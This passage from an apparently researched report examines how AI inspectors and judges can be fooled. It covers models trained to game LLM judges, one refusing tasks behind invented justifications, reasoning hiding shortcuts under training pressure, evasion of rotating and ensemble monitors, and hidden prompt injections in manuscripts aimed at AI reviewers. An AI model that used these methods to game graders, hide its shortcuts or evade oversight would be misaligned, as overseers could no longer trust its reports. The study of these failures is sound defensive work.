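The last row is a control in which the reward depended on the correct answers. The same training improved the model there, so the judges caused the lack of improvement in the other rows. In the most extreme case, the smaller model trained against a one-billion-parameter judge. By the end, the judge accepted every answer, though only 2% were correct.

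The wrong answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one that the strongest judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. A safety report that is sound except for one figure could mislead an inspector in the same way.

Within each family of models, the larger judge was harder to fool, but even the strongest judge went from accepting about a fifth of the wrong answers at the start to about half by the end. Across families, size was a poor predictor of how easily a judge was fooled. Three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of the smaller model's wrong answers. Rivals choosing an inspector would therefore have to test each candidate against an adaptive opponent.

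The process was also fast, taking roughly 800 to 3,200 scored answers, depending on the judge, before the judge accepted 30% of the wrong answers it would at first have rejected. The models received a graded score for each answer, which is more informative than a yes or no, but a party with its own copy of an open inspector could obtain such scores too. Wang's judges were all small by current standards and had to answer without reasoning first.

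*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that reason before answering. The researchers trained judges to imitate a much larger reference model. In a static test of agreement with the reference, where 100 is perfect, a judge that reasoned scored 86 and a larger one that didn't scored 88. These scores poorly predicted what would happen when other models trained against the judges.

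Models trained against judges that didn't reason eventually earned top marks from those judges but poor marks from the reference model. Models trained against the reasoning judges earned high marks from both. But when Liu and colleagues read the output of one such model, they found that it was refusing the tasks and surrounding its refusals with invented justifications and praise for itself. The reference model still failed to detect this pattern after they repeatedly rewrote its instructions to warn against it. The same outputs also scored very well on a public writing test with a different judge, which shows that the strategy transferred between models.

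Training reinforced whatever the judge accepted from these models, with no intent to deceive on their part. The same could happen at a company that used AI to prepare its compliance reports and kept revising the system until its copy of the inspector approved. The reports might then pass because they suited the inspector, even if nobody at the company intended to cheat.

### Training pressure on what a model admits

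An inspector may also read a party's own records of what it did. For an AI system, these include the reasoning it writes while working on a task. These records are useful only if the party isn't punished for writing them honestly.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted by Cheng in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives figures from a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The figures concern shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

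An inspector that read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the model's behavior got worse. If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any released model.

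Human organizations could respond similarly. If an inspector reports a violation whenever a laboratory's logs mention a skipped safety check, staff have a reason to stop recording skipped checks. Checking the logs against evidence other than staff's own accounts, such as the code or the power readings, would make these omissions less useful.

### Stakes, costs and punishment

Opponents in laboratory tests usually don't have to pay for evasion. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had ample computing power and deliberately did not measure how hard each defense was to break. They argue that a defense isn't secure if someone can break it with a day's use of a group of GPUs. This standard is reasonable for a treaty between major powers, but a small company might be unable or unwilling to pay for the same attack.

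A party may also have to give something up to make a violation look lawful. Hiding training among other work, for example, slows the training. If only a tenth of the chips' time goes to training, a run that needed 10,000 chips needs 100,000 to finish on schedule, and acquiring them might attract attention. Rahman and Tajdari argue that this makes such evasion uneconomical for the largest models, but they leave the loss of performance under the most informed attacks to future work. Wang's models did not have to give anything up, because a wrong answer was as easy to write as a correct one.

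The experiments also leave out punishment. An attacker in a laboratory can fail a thousand times and still count as successful. If each attempt against a real inspector carried a 30% chance of detection, a party that needed ten attempts would have less than a 3% chance of going undetected. The laboratory results are therefore most relevant to open inspectors, and probably overstate the danger to an inspector that a party can test only through official inspections.

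Real stakes could change the results in either direction. A government that wanted to hide a weapons program could spend far more on evasion than any research team has. It might also decide not to cheat, because it could never be sure that its private copy matched the real inspection exactly. The contestants who attacked the 12 defenses didn't have this worry, because they lost only time when an attempt failed.

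## Laboratory tests of rotation, randomization and ensembles

A party that can copy an inspector can rehearse against it, but only if it knows which model will judge it. Designers have tried three ways of using several models to make rehearsal less useful. *Rotation* replaces the inspector periodically, so what a party learned about the old one goes out of date. *Randomization* draws one model from a pool for each inspection, so a trick that works on only some of the models may fail. Unlike the stable mixtures described earlier, this relies on the party not knowing which model it will face. An *ensemble* has several models judge the same material. If one "violation" verdict is enough, the party has to fool all of them.

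As with the two-inspector pool in the deterrence calculation, the gain depends on how little the models' blind spots overlap.

### Defenses that move

Security researchers call rotation and randomization *moving target defenses*. *MTDeep* (2017) proposes picking a model at random for each image. Switching between models can reduce accuracy on ordinary images, so *MTDeep* treats the choice as a game against the attacker and uses the game's equilibrium to set the probability of picking each model.

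*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticizes designs that draw from three to six models known to the attacker. With so few, an attacker may be able to construct one input that misleads them all. The paper proposes instead that each device generate an ensemble of models locally.

*Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes Morphence, a system that combines randomization with rotation. It generates a pool of models from one base model and selects among them with some randomness. After a set number of queries, it replaces the whole pool with a new one generated in advance.

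### Transfer and fingerprinting

Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested these designs on malware detectors, comparing MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (a later version of the visual-sensing design) and their own StratDef, which switches strategically among models of different kinds. The least informed attackers saw only verdicts and didn't know they faced a moving target defense. In a transfer attack, these attackers trained substitute models on the verdicts and submitted disguised programs that fooled the substitutes. In a query attack, they altered a program and resubmitted it until it passed or they ran out of attempts.

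| Data | Transfer attacks that succeeded, average (highest) | Query attacks that succeeded, average (highest) |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (Android) | 56% (96%) | 72% (99%) |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 50% (96%) | 90% (100%) |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 13% (42%) | 69% (91%) |

Most defenses failed within 100 to 150 queries. Transfer attacks did worst on the Windows data, where attackers could add features to a program but not remove them. This result supports Hardt and colleagues' advice to rely on evidence that is hard to fake.

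Some of the moving defenses were nearly static. MTDeep's calculation of the best odds led it to use the same model every time, and DeepMTD's answers barely varied. If a disguise fooled either defense once, it fooled that defense 100 times out of 100. Morphence was equally predictable until it reached its query limit.

StratDef did vary. When the attackers resubmitted disguises from the transfer attack, 95% passed on DREBIN, 65% on AndroZoo and 53% on SLEIPNIR. If the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, an inspector with the 53% pass rate would have to inspect about 21% of the time to deter a party. With the 95% pass rate, even constant inspection would not be enough. StratDef was among the most robust designs overall in a comparison run by its own designers, but it too failed against some query attacks.

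Rashid and Such also worked out when Morphence changed its models. They submitted the same program thousands of times, watched for changes in the verdict, and estimated that their test version replaced its pool of models about every 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish an attack before the next change. Rashid and Such recommend that defenders base the timing of changes on the clock or on chance instead of on users' queries, and assume that the schedule will leak.

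An inspector that issues only a few verdicts a year would be much harder to fingerprint in this way. But parties to a treaty might already know the schedule and hold copies of every model in the pool, which would make them better informed than any attacker in these tests.

### Changing the settings of a power grid

Rotation may be more effective when it changes the physical facts that a deception has to match. Grid operators detect false sensor readings by checking whether they fit a model of the network, but an attacker who knows the model can forge readings that fit. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, simulated a defense in which the operator changes the electrical properties of some power lines, so that readings forged for the old settings no longer fit. On a test network with 118 nodes, their method detected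 98.5% of such forgeries with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

They then let the attacker learn from measurements taken after the changes. Detection fell as the measurements accumulated, and it fell fastest when the operator used a conventional method that picked similar settings under similar conditions. Generating five candidate settings and using the highest-rated one slowed the decline. Choosing among the five at random kept detection substantially higher. By the same logic, an inspectorate that always uses its best model for a given case makes its choice of model easier to predict.

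Xiao and Weng leave for future work whether the benefit would last against attackers who learn to recognize recurring settings. The comparison with AI inspectors is also imperfect, because a change to the power lines makes the old forgery physically inconsistent, whereas a new language model may accept the same false report as the old one.

### A second classifier and rotating test questions

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether a second classifier could expose an attack on the first. The attacks added strings of text to 100 harmful requests to make a classifier called DeBERTa rate them as safe, and DeBERTa rated 49 of them safe. The best second classifier disagreed strongly enough with DeBERTa to raise an alarm on 46 of the 49. Two extra classifiers together caught 48, and adding a third caught no more.

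Each additional classifier also adds false alarms. Leong set each one to flag about 5% of ordinary inputs, so three classifiers with independent false alarms would together flag about 14%.

These attacks targeted only DeBERTa. In a separate experiment, Leong let the attacker optimize against two versions of the same model at once. Of 13 requests that both versions had initially flagged, 6 got past both. When the attacker optimized against only one version, 1 of 6 requests got past both. The samples are small, and two unrelated models would probably be harder to evade together. Still, a party with copies of every model in the pool could optimize against all of them at once, as this attacker did with two.

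Leong also studied rotating secret test questions. For each session with an AI model, a secret key selected a factual question, such as one about the capital of Japan, and an abnormal answer would raise an alarm. Attackers couldn't predict the question, but simple rules recognized 38% to 60% of the questions by their short factual form. An attacker could then suspend the attack while the model answered. An inspectorate that wrote new test cases every year in the same style could have the same problem.

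Vague replies, such as requests for more context, also went unflagged in all 150 sessions with one model and 80 of 100 with another. Leong attributes this to a lenient scoring rule, not to rotation. The study didn't test rotating classifiers, and Leong draws no conclusion about them.

### Why independence matters

Suppose three inspectors each miss 20% of violations, and a "violation" verdict from any one of them is enough to flag a case. If their errors are independent, all three miss a violation 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time.

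Now suppose that 15% of violations fall in a blind spot that all three share. To bring each inspector's total to 20%, it must also miss about 5.9% of the remaining violations. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, adapt a formula for such cases from reliability engineering:

joint miss rate = s + (1 − s) × qᵏ

Here s is the shared blind spot, q is each inspector's miss rate on everything else, and k is the number of inspectors. With s = 0.15, q = 0.059 and k = 3, the combined miss rate is 15.02%. Adding more inspectors with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 15%. Pairing one of them with an inspector whose errors are independent would lower it to 4%.

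Even the figure of 15% is an average over all violations, and an adaptive party would choose one from the shared blind spot.

Inspectors built by different developers may still fail on the same cases, because some inputs are harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

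The rule for combining verdicts matters too. The table adds the assumption that each inspector independently raises false alarms on 5% of lawful cases.

| "Violation" votes needed | Misses if errors are independent | Misses with a shared 15% blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 48.8% | 29.1% | 0.01% |

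When the ensemble's members share a blind spot, raising an alarm on one vote instead of two barely reduces misses but produces about twenty times as many false alarms. A majority vote is then the better choice, though it mainly protects honest parties.

### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

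Models from different companies can also be less independent than they appear. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Rivals who chose one model from each company might believe they had two independent inspectors when in effect they had one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such similarity does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one implies the other. Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number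 of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Under this formula, a panel of equally correlated judges could not provide more than about 2.6 independent votes, however large it was. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Its majority verdicts were right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

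Choosing more varied models didn't solve the problem. Pairs of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, apart from one unstable method that sometimes made the panel worse.

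Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a field closer to regulation. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could tell which one without already knowing the answer.

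*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much two models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, and that models acting as judges favored models similar to themselves. In one case, a judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A laboratory that used a model similar to the inspector to write its compliance reports might therefore receive lenient verdicts.

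All these studies measured ordinary mistakes, and deliberate attacks may transfer less easily from one model to another. Leong took 50 strings that had fooled DeBERTa and tried them on Llama Guard, a larger classifier of a different type, and none fooled it. A varied pool may therefore protect well against strings tailored to one model but poorly against a plausible report that every model misclassifies. An adaptive party would have good reason to prefer the plausible report.

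### What each measure costs in transparency

Using several models makes the parties' prior examination longer and may limit what a party can know about the model in use.

| Measure | What each party must examine | When it may learn which model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation within a fixed pool | Every model in the pool | Too late to prepare for that model |
| Rotation to new models | Every replacement | Too late to prepare for that model |
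| Random draw | Every model in the pool | After it has committed to its data |
| Ensemble | Every member | At any time |

Each model in a pool of ten has to be searched for leaks and hidden instructions. If one model is compromised, a random draw selects it in a tenth of inspections. In an ensemble where a single "violation" vote is enough for a finding, that model could cause a finding against a party every time. A random draw also requires a procedure that neither side can rig.

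New models are the hardest to reconcile with transparency. If the parties examine a replacement before it enters service, they can also rehearse against it, and without that examination each has to trust that the other has not tampered with it. Morphence avoids this conflict because one operator generates and controls all the models, but rival states have no such operator.

An ensemble requires no secrecy, so it is the most compatible with prior examination, but the parties must agree on how to resolve split verdicts. Suppose each side supplies one model and a neutral country supplies a third. If one "violation" vote is enough, a state can accuse its rival by supplying a harsh model. If all three must agree, a state can protect itself by supplying a lenient one. A majority rule prevents both, but the neutral country's model then settles the verdict whenever the other two disagree.

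The parties must also decide whether to publish the individual votes. Publishing three yes-or-no votes can reveal up to three bits per inspection instead of one, and it shows a cheating party which models it still has to fool. If the votes stay secret, an honest party that fails can't tell whether all the models found a violation or only one did.

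## Records of spam filters, malware detectors and AI paper reviewers

Spammers and malware writers have been adapting to real classifiers for more than twenty years, with money at stake, whereas opponents in laboratory tests usually work for a few weeks on a task set by researchers. The classifiers' makers have tried many of the same defenses, including secrecy, ensembles and frequent replacement. More recently, some scientists have begun adapting their manuscripts to AI reviewers.

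### Word-based filters and added words

Word-based statistical spam filters began to spread in 2002. They use mail that users have labeled to learn how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Spammers responded first by disguising words common in spam, for instance by writing "vi@gra", and then by adding words common in legitimate messages.

Paul Graham, an early champion of these filters, argued in December 2002 that padding would fail, as *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts. He reasoned that the most innocent words in a person's mail are the names of friends and the terms used at work. These words differ from one recipient to the next, and spammers have no way to learn them. In effect, each user has a different inspector with private training data.

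Graham-Cumming's own tests partly supported this. When he padded spam with random words, only 0.04% of the messages got through. Padding worked when the sender could learn which messages had arrived, but finding a useful set of words took 10,000 messages to a single user, which few spammers would send to reach one mailbox.

Filters that many people share don't have this protection. Lowd and Meek tested two of them in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), using 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. The first, naive Bayes, treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. The second, maximum entropy, adjusts the weights of all the words together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false-alarm rate of 10%, part of which reflected users' labeling mistakes, and estimated how many added words would get half the blocked spam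 through.

| What the spammer can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public collections of text | 112 | 149 |
| Send 3,000 to 4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

A spammer who couldn't see the filter or get any feedback from it had to add more words, but 150 were still enough to get a message through. Random dictionary words, however, made a message look more like spam because so many spammers were already using them.

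In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer misses than naive Bayes. But it gave some words very large weights, so a spammer who could find those words needed fewer of them to fool it than to fool naive Bayes. Rivals who chose an inspector by its accuracy on ordinary material could likewise pick the one that is easier to fool.

Whether the testing is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages a reasonable number for someone who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. A state protecting a secret weapons program would be closer to the first case.

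### Retraining as a remedy and as an opening

Frequent retraining was the only defense Lowd and Meek found effective. Padding spam with words from lists they built using test messages reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After they retrained the filters on examples of padded spam, both blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

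This test favored the defender, because the spammer kept using the same word lists after the filters had learned them. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find new lists. That may well be true for a mail provider that retrains every week, but it probably would not be for an inspector that needs two governments' approval for each new version.

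Retraining also gives opponents a way to influence the next filter. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a popular word-based filter, assuming that users regularly retrained it on the mail they received. Their simulated attacker sent messages full of ordinary English words. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, so it began to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When such messages made up just 1% of the training mail, the filter blocked or flagged as possible spam so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using the filter. However, the messages were extremely long, which might have made them detectable.

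In a narrower attack, the attacker tried to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending the victim spam containing words the email was likely to include. With 300 attack messages, guessing 30% of each target email's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targeted emails.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defense that measures how training on each new message affects the filter's accuracy and excludes harmful ones. In a small experiment, it identified every message from the broad attack without flagging any ordinary spam as harmful. It failed against the narrow attack, whose harm appears only when the targeted email arrives.

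An AI inspector that learns from the material it examines could be influenced in a similar way. A party could use its own submissions to train the inspector to treat lawful conduct as suspicious, which might cause false alarms about its rival. A party that wanted to leave an agreement might benefit as much from discrediting the inspector as from making it lenient.

### Which tricks died out

Archives of old spam show what happened after filters began to recognize a trick. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues compared 2.2 million spam messages, collected between 1998 and 2010, with six versions of the filter SpamAssassin released between 2002 and 2009. SpamAssassin is open source, so spammers could read its rules. Each rule adds points to a message's score if it finds a particular sign of spam.

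Each version's new rules matched the most spam around its release and less afterward, except for the 2009 version, which was too recent to judge. Release 3.2.0, from January 2007, was the best of the six versions on more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Some of this decline would have happened without any adaptation, because developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and common tricks may go out of fashion anyway. Guerra and colleagues did not compare these tricks with equally common ones that filters ignored. They also cite a 2004 analysis of 2,500 messages in which Sullivan concluded that spam changed slowly and that its volatility was a myth.

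Tracking individual spam tricks is more informative. In 2006, Pu and Webb divided them into those that became extinct and those that coexisted with the filters. Guerra and colleagues later measured how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it, and found both patterns.

| Sign of spam | Share of spam before detection | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Forged message number in the style of Outlook | 23% | 1% |
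| Invalid date | 23% | 4% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a name based on its numerical address | 2% | 9% |
| Sending computer gives no domain name | 3% | 9% |

The first three signs were easy to remove, since spammers only had to correct their software or stop using capitals. Of the ten persistent signs that Guerra and colleagues list, five concern how the sending computer identifies itself. They don't explain why these five lasted. Spammers may have been sending from hijacked home computers and been unable to easily obtain reputable mail servers, or the rules may have added too few points for spammers to care. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because illegal characters in the subject line were easy to remove and also persisted until about 2008.

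Many spammers never adapted much. Every version of the filter, including the one from 2002, recognized most of the messages in a group that made up about two-fifths of the archive. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders relied on old bulk-mailing software or still believed that old methods worked. An average over all spammers therefore understates what the most capable ones could do, and a treaty inspector would have to be judged against those.

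Old tricks could also return. In 2010, the newest filter release was the best detector for 60% of spam, but the 2007 release was the best for more than 15%, and its share was growing. The newest release had dropped 253 older rules. Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed the gap, and they propose combining old and new filters. An inspectorate that rotates its models can likewise reopen a blind spot by retiring the model that had closed it, so it would do well to keep running some of its old tests.

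Large mail providers now rely heavily on who sent a message as well as what it says. Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since 2024, and Microsoft introduced similar requirements for its consumer mail services in 2025. Authentication links a message to a domain, so the provider can consider how recipients have responded to earlier mail from that domain. A spammer can reword a message in seconds, but a good sending record takes time to build and one spam campaign can ruin it. Spammers can still hijack trusted accounts, but relying on sending records makes each attempt take more work. A sending record is the kind of hard-to-fake evidence that Hardt and colleagues recommend.

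### Cylance and the fixed malware detector

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced that they had found a general way to bypass Cylance's antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or benign. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which warns the public about software flaws, described the case in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

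The researchers studied the product and found that it relied too heavily on particular details of a file. They could make it accept most known malicious programs, including several common families of malware, by adding material to the file without rewriting the program itself. Once someone had found the weakness, even unsophisticated attackers could use it.

The researchers reported that about 85% of the malicious files they tried got past the detector. Cylance reported 50% in its own tests. The difference matters for deterrence. If the penalty for a violation is nine times the gain, deterring violations takes an inspection rate of 20% when the detector catches half of the disguised files, and 67% when it catches 15%.

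Either side may have tested an unrepresentative set of files, and each had an interest in the result. Graham-Cumming noticed the same problem with spam. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said padding defeated word-based filters, while a company that sold a word-based filter said padding had little effect. Rivals who bring their own tests of a proposed inspector to a negotiation will probably disagree in the same way, so they have a reason to agree on the test material first.

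Cylance's model was already an ensemble, with unusual features meant to help it recognize trusted programs, but this did not prevent the failure. An ensemble can still fail when its models share a blind spot.

Cylance released a repair on July 21, three days after the researchers published their findings. The repair added checks for tampering, changed the model so that it could detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said the flaw was fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised developers to keep using other detection methods alongside machine learning.

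Distribution shift can also make a malware detector outdated without anyone attacking it. Cylance called its models "living models" that need periodic retraining. An inspector of AI laboratories would face the same problem, since research methods change within months.

### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Scientific papers resemble the material an answer-only inspector would read more closely than spam does. Many reviewers now consult language models, with or without permission. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Authors can't be sure whether an AI will read their paper, or which AI, but they can prepare for the possibility.

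In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints, papers posted online before formal review, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favorable. Lin (2025) found 18 such preprints through targeted searches and analyzed them in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Ten asked only for a positive review, three only for acceptance, and two for both. The other three dictated which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

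Seven of the 18 papers contained the same sentence, and most of the others shared wording with at least one other. Lin infers that authors copied the instructions from one another. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* traces the idea to a social media post by an Nvidia researcher the previous November. Very few of these authors can have studied a particular AI reviewer. One person's suggestion was enough to start the practice, which spread among researchers within months.

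Some authors defended the instructions as traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a trap could have asked for something harmless and conspicuous, whereas all of these instructions benefited the author.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. Lin calls the count of 18 a lower bound and warns against treating it as a rate. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites or in published papers. But authors could have put hidden instructions in the version they sent for review and removed them before making the paper public, and the searches would have missed those cases.

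Later cases support that suspicion. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint in which the researcher Nick Brown found an instruction hidden in a figure, though the journal version did not contain it. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that a biomechanics journal published another article with such instructions still in the text. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted that article in November 2026. According to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), the authors confirmed that they had inserted the instruction into a revised version of the manuscript, so a check of first submissions alone would have missed it.

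Whether the injected instructions work depends on the model and on what the reviewer asks it to do. In Lin's tests, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Lin cites another experiment in which injected text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. Tomorrow's Publisher summarizes a simulation of medical peer review in which, under some conditions, recommendations to accept rose from none to nearly all. Giving the AI stricter instructions did not reliably prevent this. Wang and colleagues found little evidence about effects on the real decisions of conferences and journals.

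The retraction gives some support to Rowstron's argument that planted text is risky because it leaves evidence. The paper was retracted over a sentence anyone could recognize as an attempt at manipulation. But the journal had already published the paper, and outsiders noticed the sentence only because it was public, whereas private material in an inspection would have no outside readers.

### Rewording without hidden text

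An author can also influence an AI reviewer without hiding anything. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) describes a method that rewrites only a paper's abstract and leaves the science unchanged. The most effective version succeeded about 38% of the time. It raised the average rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with one commercial model and by 0.88 with another. Among papers the AI had first recommended rejecting, it succeeded more than half the time. It took about five minutes and one dollar per paper, and required no knowledge of the reviewing model.

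Authors who can revise the whole paper in response to feedback do better. In an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, researchers kept the evidence fixed and repeatedly changed the presentation in response to an AI reviewer's comments. This succeeded 75.1% of the time across three models and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points. Some criticisms became milder or disappeared, although the underlying weaknesses remained.

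Screening software can search for concealed instructions, but a paper reworded to please an AI reviewer contains none. The rewording is also hard to tell apart from honest editing, since a clearer abstract is a real improvement. A precise rule against it is harder to write than one against hidden text, because writing to please the reviewer includes much of what authors have always done.

AI reviewers seem to be vulnerable to this partly because a paper's substance has only a weak effect on their scores. In another experiment in the survey, researchers took 133 accepted papers and made 391 edits that broke a critical link between evidence and conclusion, along with 540 edits that left the argument sound. The AI reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. An inspector like this would give a polished paper a good score despite a fatal flaw, so a dishonest party could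 polish the paper instead of fixing the flaw.

Auditors' accuracy rose from 55% to 82% when researchers gave them the code, logs and records of how a program had run as well as the paper. A laboratory could falsify these records too, but it would have to make them all consistent.

### How conferences responded

Conferences began to write rules for both authors and reviewers. AISTATS 2026, a conference on statistics and AI, classed hidden instructions seeking favorable reviews as misconduct and banned reviewers from using language models. AAAI, a general AI conference, instead gave every paper an official AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews contain no scores, and authors eventually see them. People still make the decision, so an author gains less by fooling the AI, and anyone can challenge what it wrote.

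The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) inspected its own reviewers. ICML 2026 let some reviewers use AI and assigned others, who had agreed to it, to a policy that banned AI. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, reviewers who break their assigned policy may have their own papers rejected.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain how the organizers enforced their policy in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. In each paper, the organizers hid an instruction, which only an AI was likely to read, to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of a reviewer being assigned any given pair was less than one in ten billion, so finding both phrases in a review was strong evidence that an AI had written it. People then checked every flagged review. In trials before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction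 more than 80% of the time.

The organizers found violations in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the violators. They detected all of the violations through the concealed instructions, even though the method was easy to evade and was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues think it may have caught only the most careless users.

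Publishing an inspection method therefore does not mean that everyone will adapt to it, even when doing so is easy and the penalty is serious. Many of these reviewers may not have heard of the method, whereas a government would have specialists whose job was to know about it. The count also does not show how many reviewers removed the instruction or rewrote the AI's text, so the detection rate in real use is unknown.

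NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, used hidden instructions in 2026 but disclosed less about them. Its organizers told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). The secrecy exposed honest authors to false suspicion. Sören Auer, a reviewer, found an instruction in a paper, assumed that its authors had planted it, and at first rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection after finding another instruction in a second paper. The organizers have been telling reviewers who notice the instructions not to penalize the papers.

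Reviewers also disagreed about whether such a trap was acceptable. Auer thought it treated colleagues as suspects and damaged the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, reported overwhelming support from researchers who were tired of careless AI reviews.

In August 2026, Echtler (2026) asked CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, to publish the instructions and name the model behind its new AI-assisted rejections. This information would let authors check the criteria, but also test their papers on the same model before submitting.

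ICML avoided general-purpose software for detecting AI writing, for good reason. In an audit of 969 papers submitted to NeurIPS, one such detector gave 28.2% its maximum score when it judged whole documents. When it judged 100-word passages, the share with high-confidence results fell to 12.7%. Anyone accused of using AI could reasonably object to a result that depends this much on a technical setting.

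It is still unclear whether authors have changed their methods in response to the new rules. Wang and colleagues found hardly any studies that follow a conference after it introduces a defense, through the authors' reaction and the conference's next move. A shift from hidden text to rewording is plausible, but the evidence so far comes mostly from researchers' own experiments.

### Differences from treaty inspection

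Cylance could repair its detector in three days because it needed nobody's permission. Customers' computers installed the new version automatically. Under a treaty, both sides would have to examine a replacement before accepting it. If that took six months, they would have to suspend inspections or keep using an inspector with a known blind spot. Skylight Cyber also published its finding, which a state with the same discovery would avoid doing.

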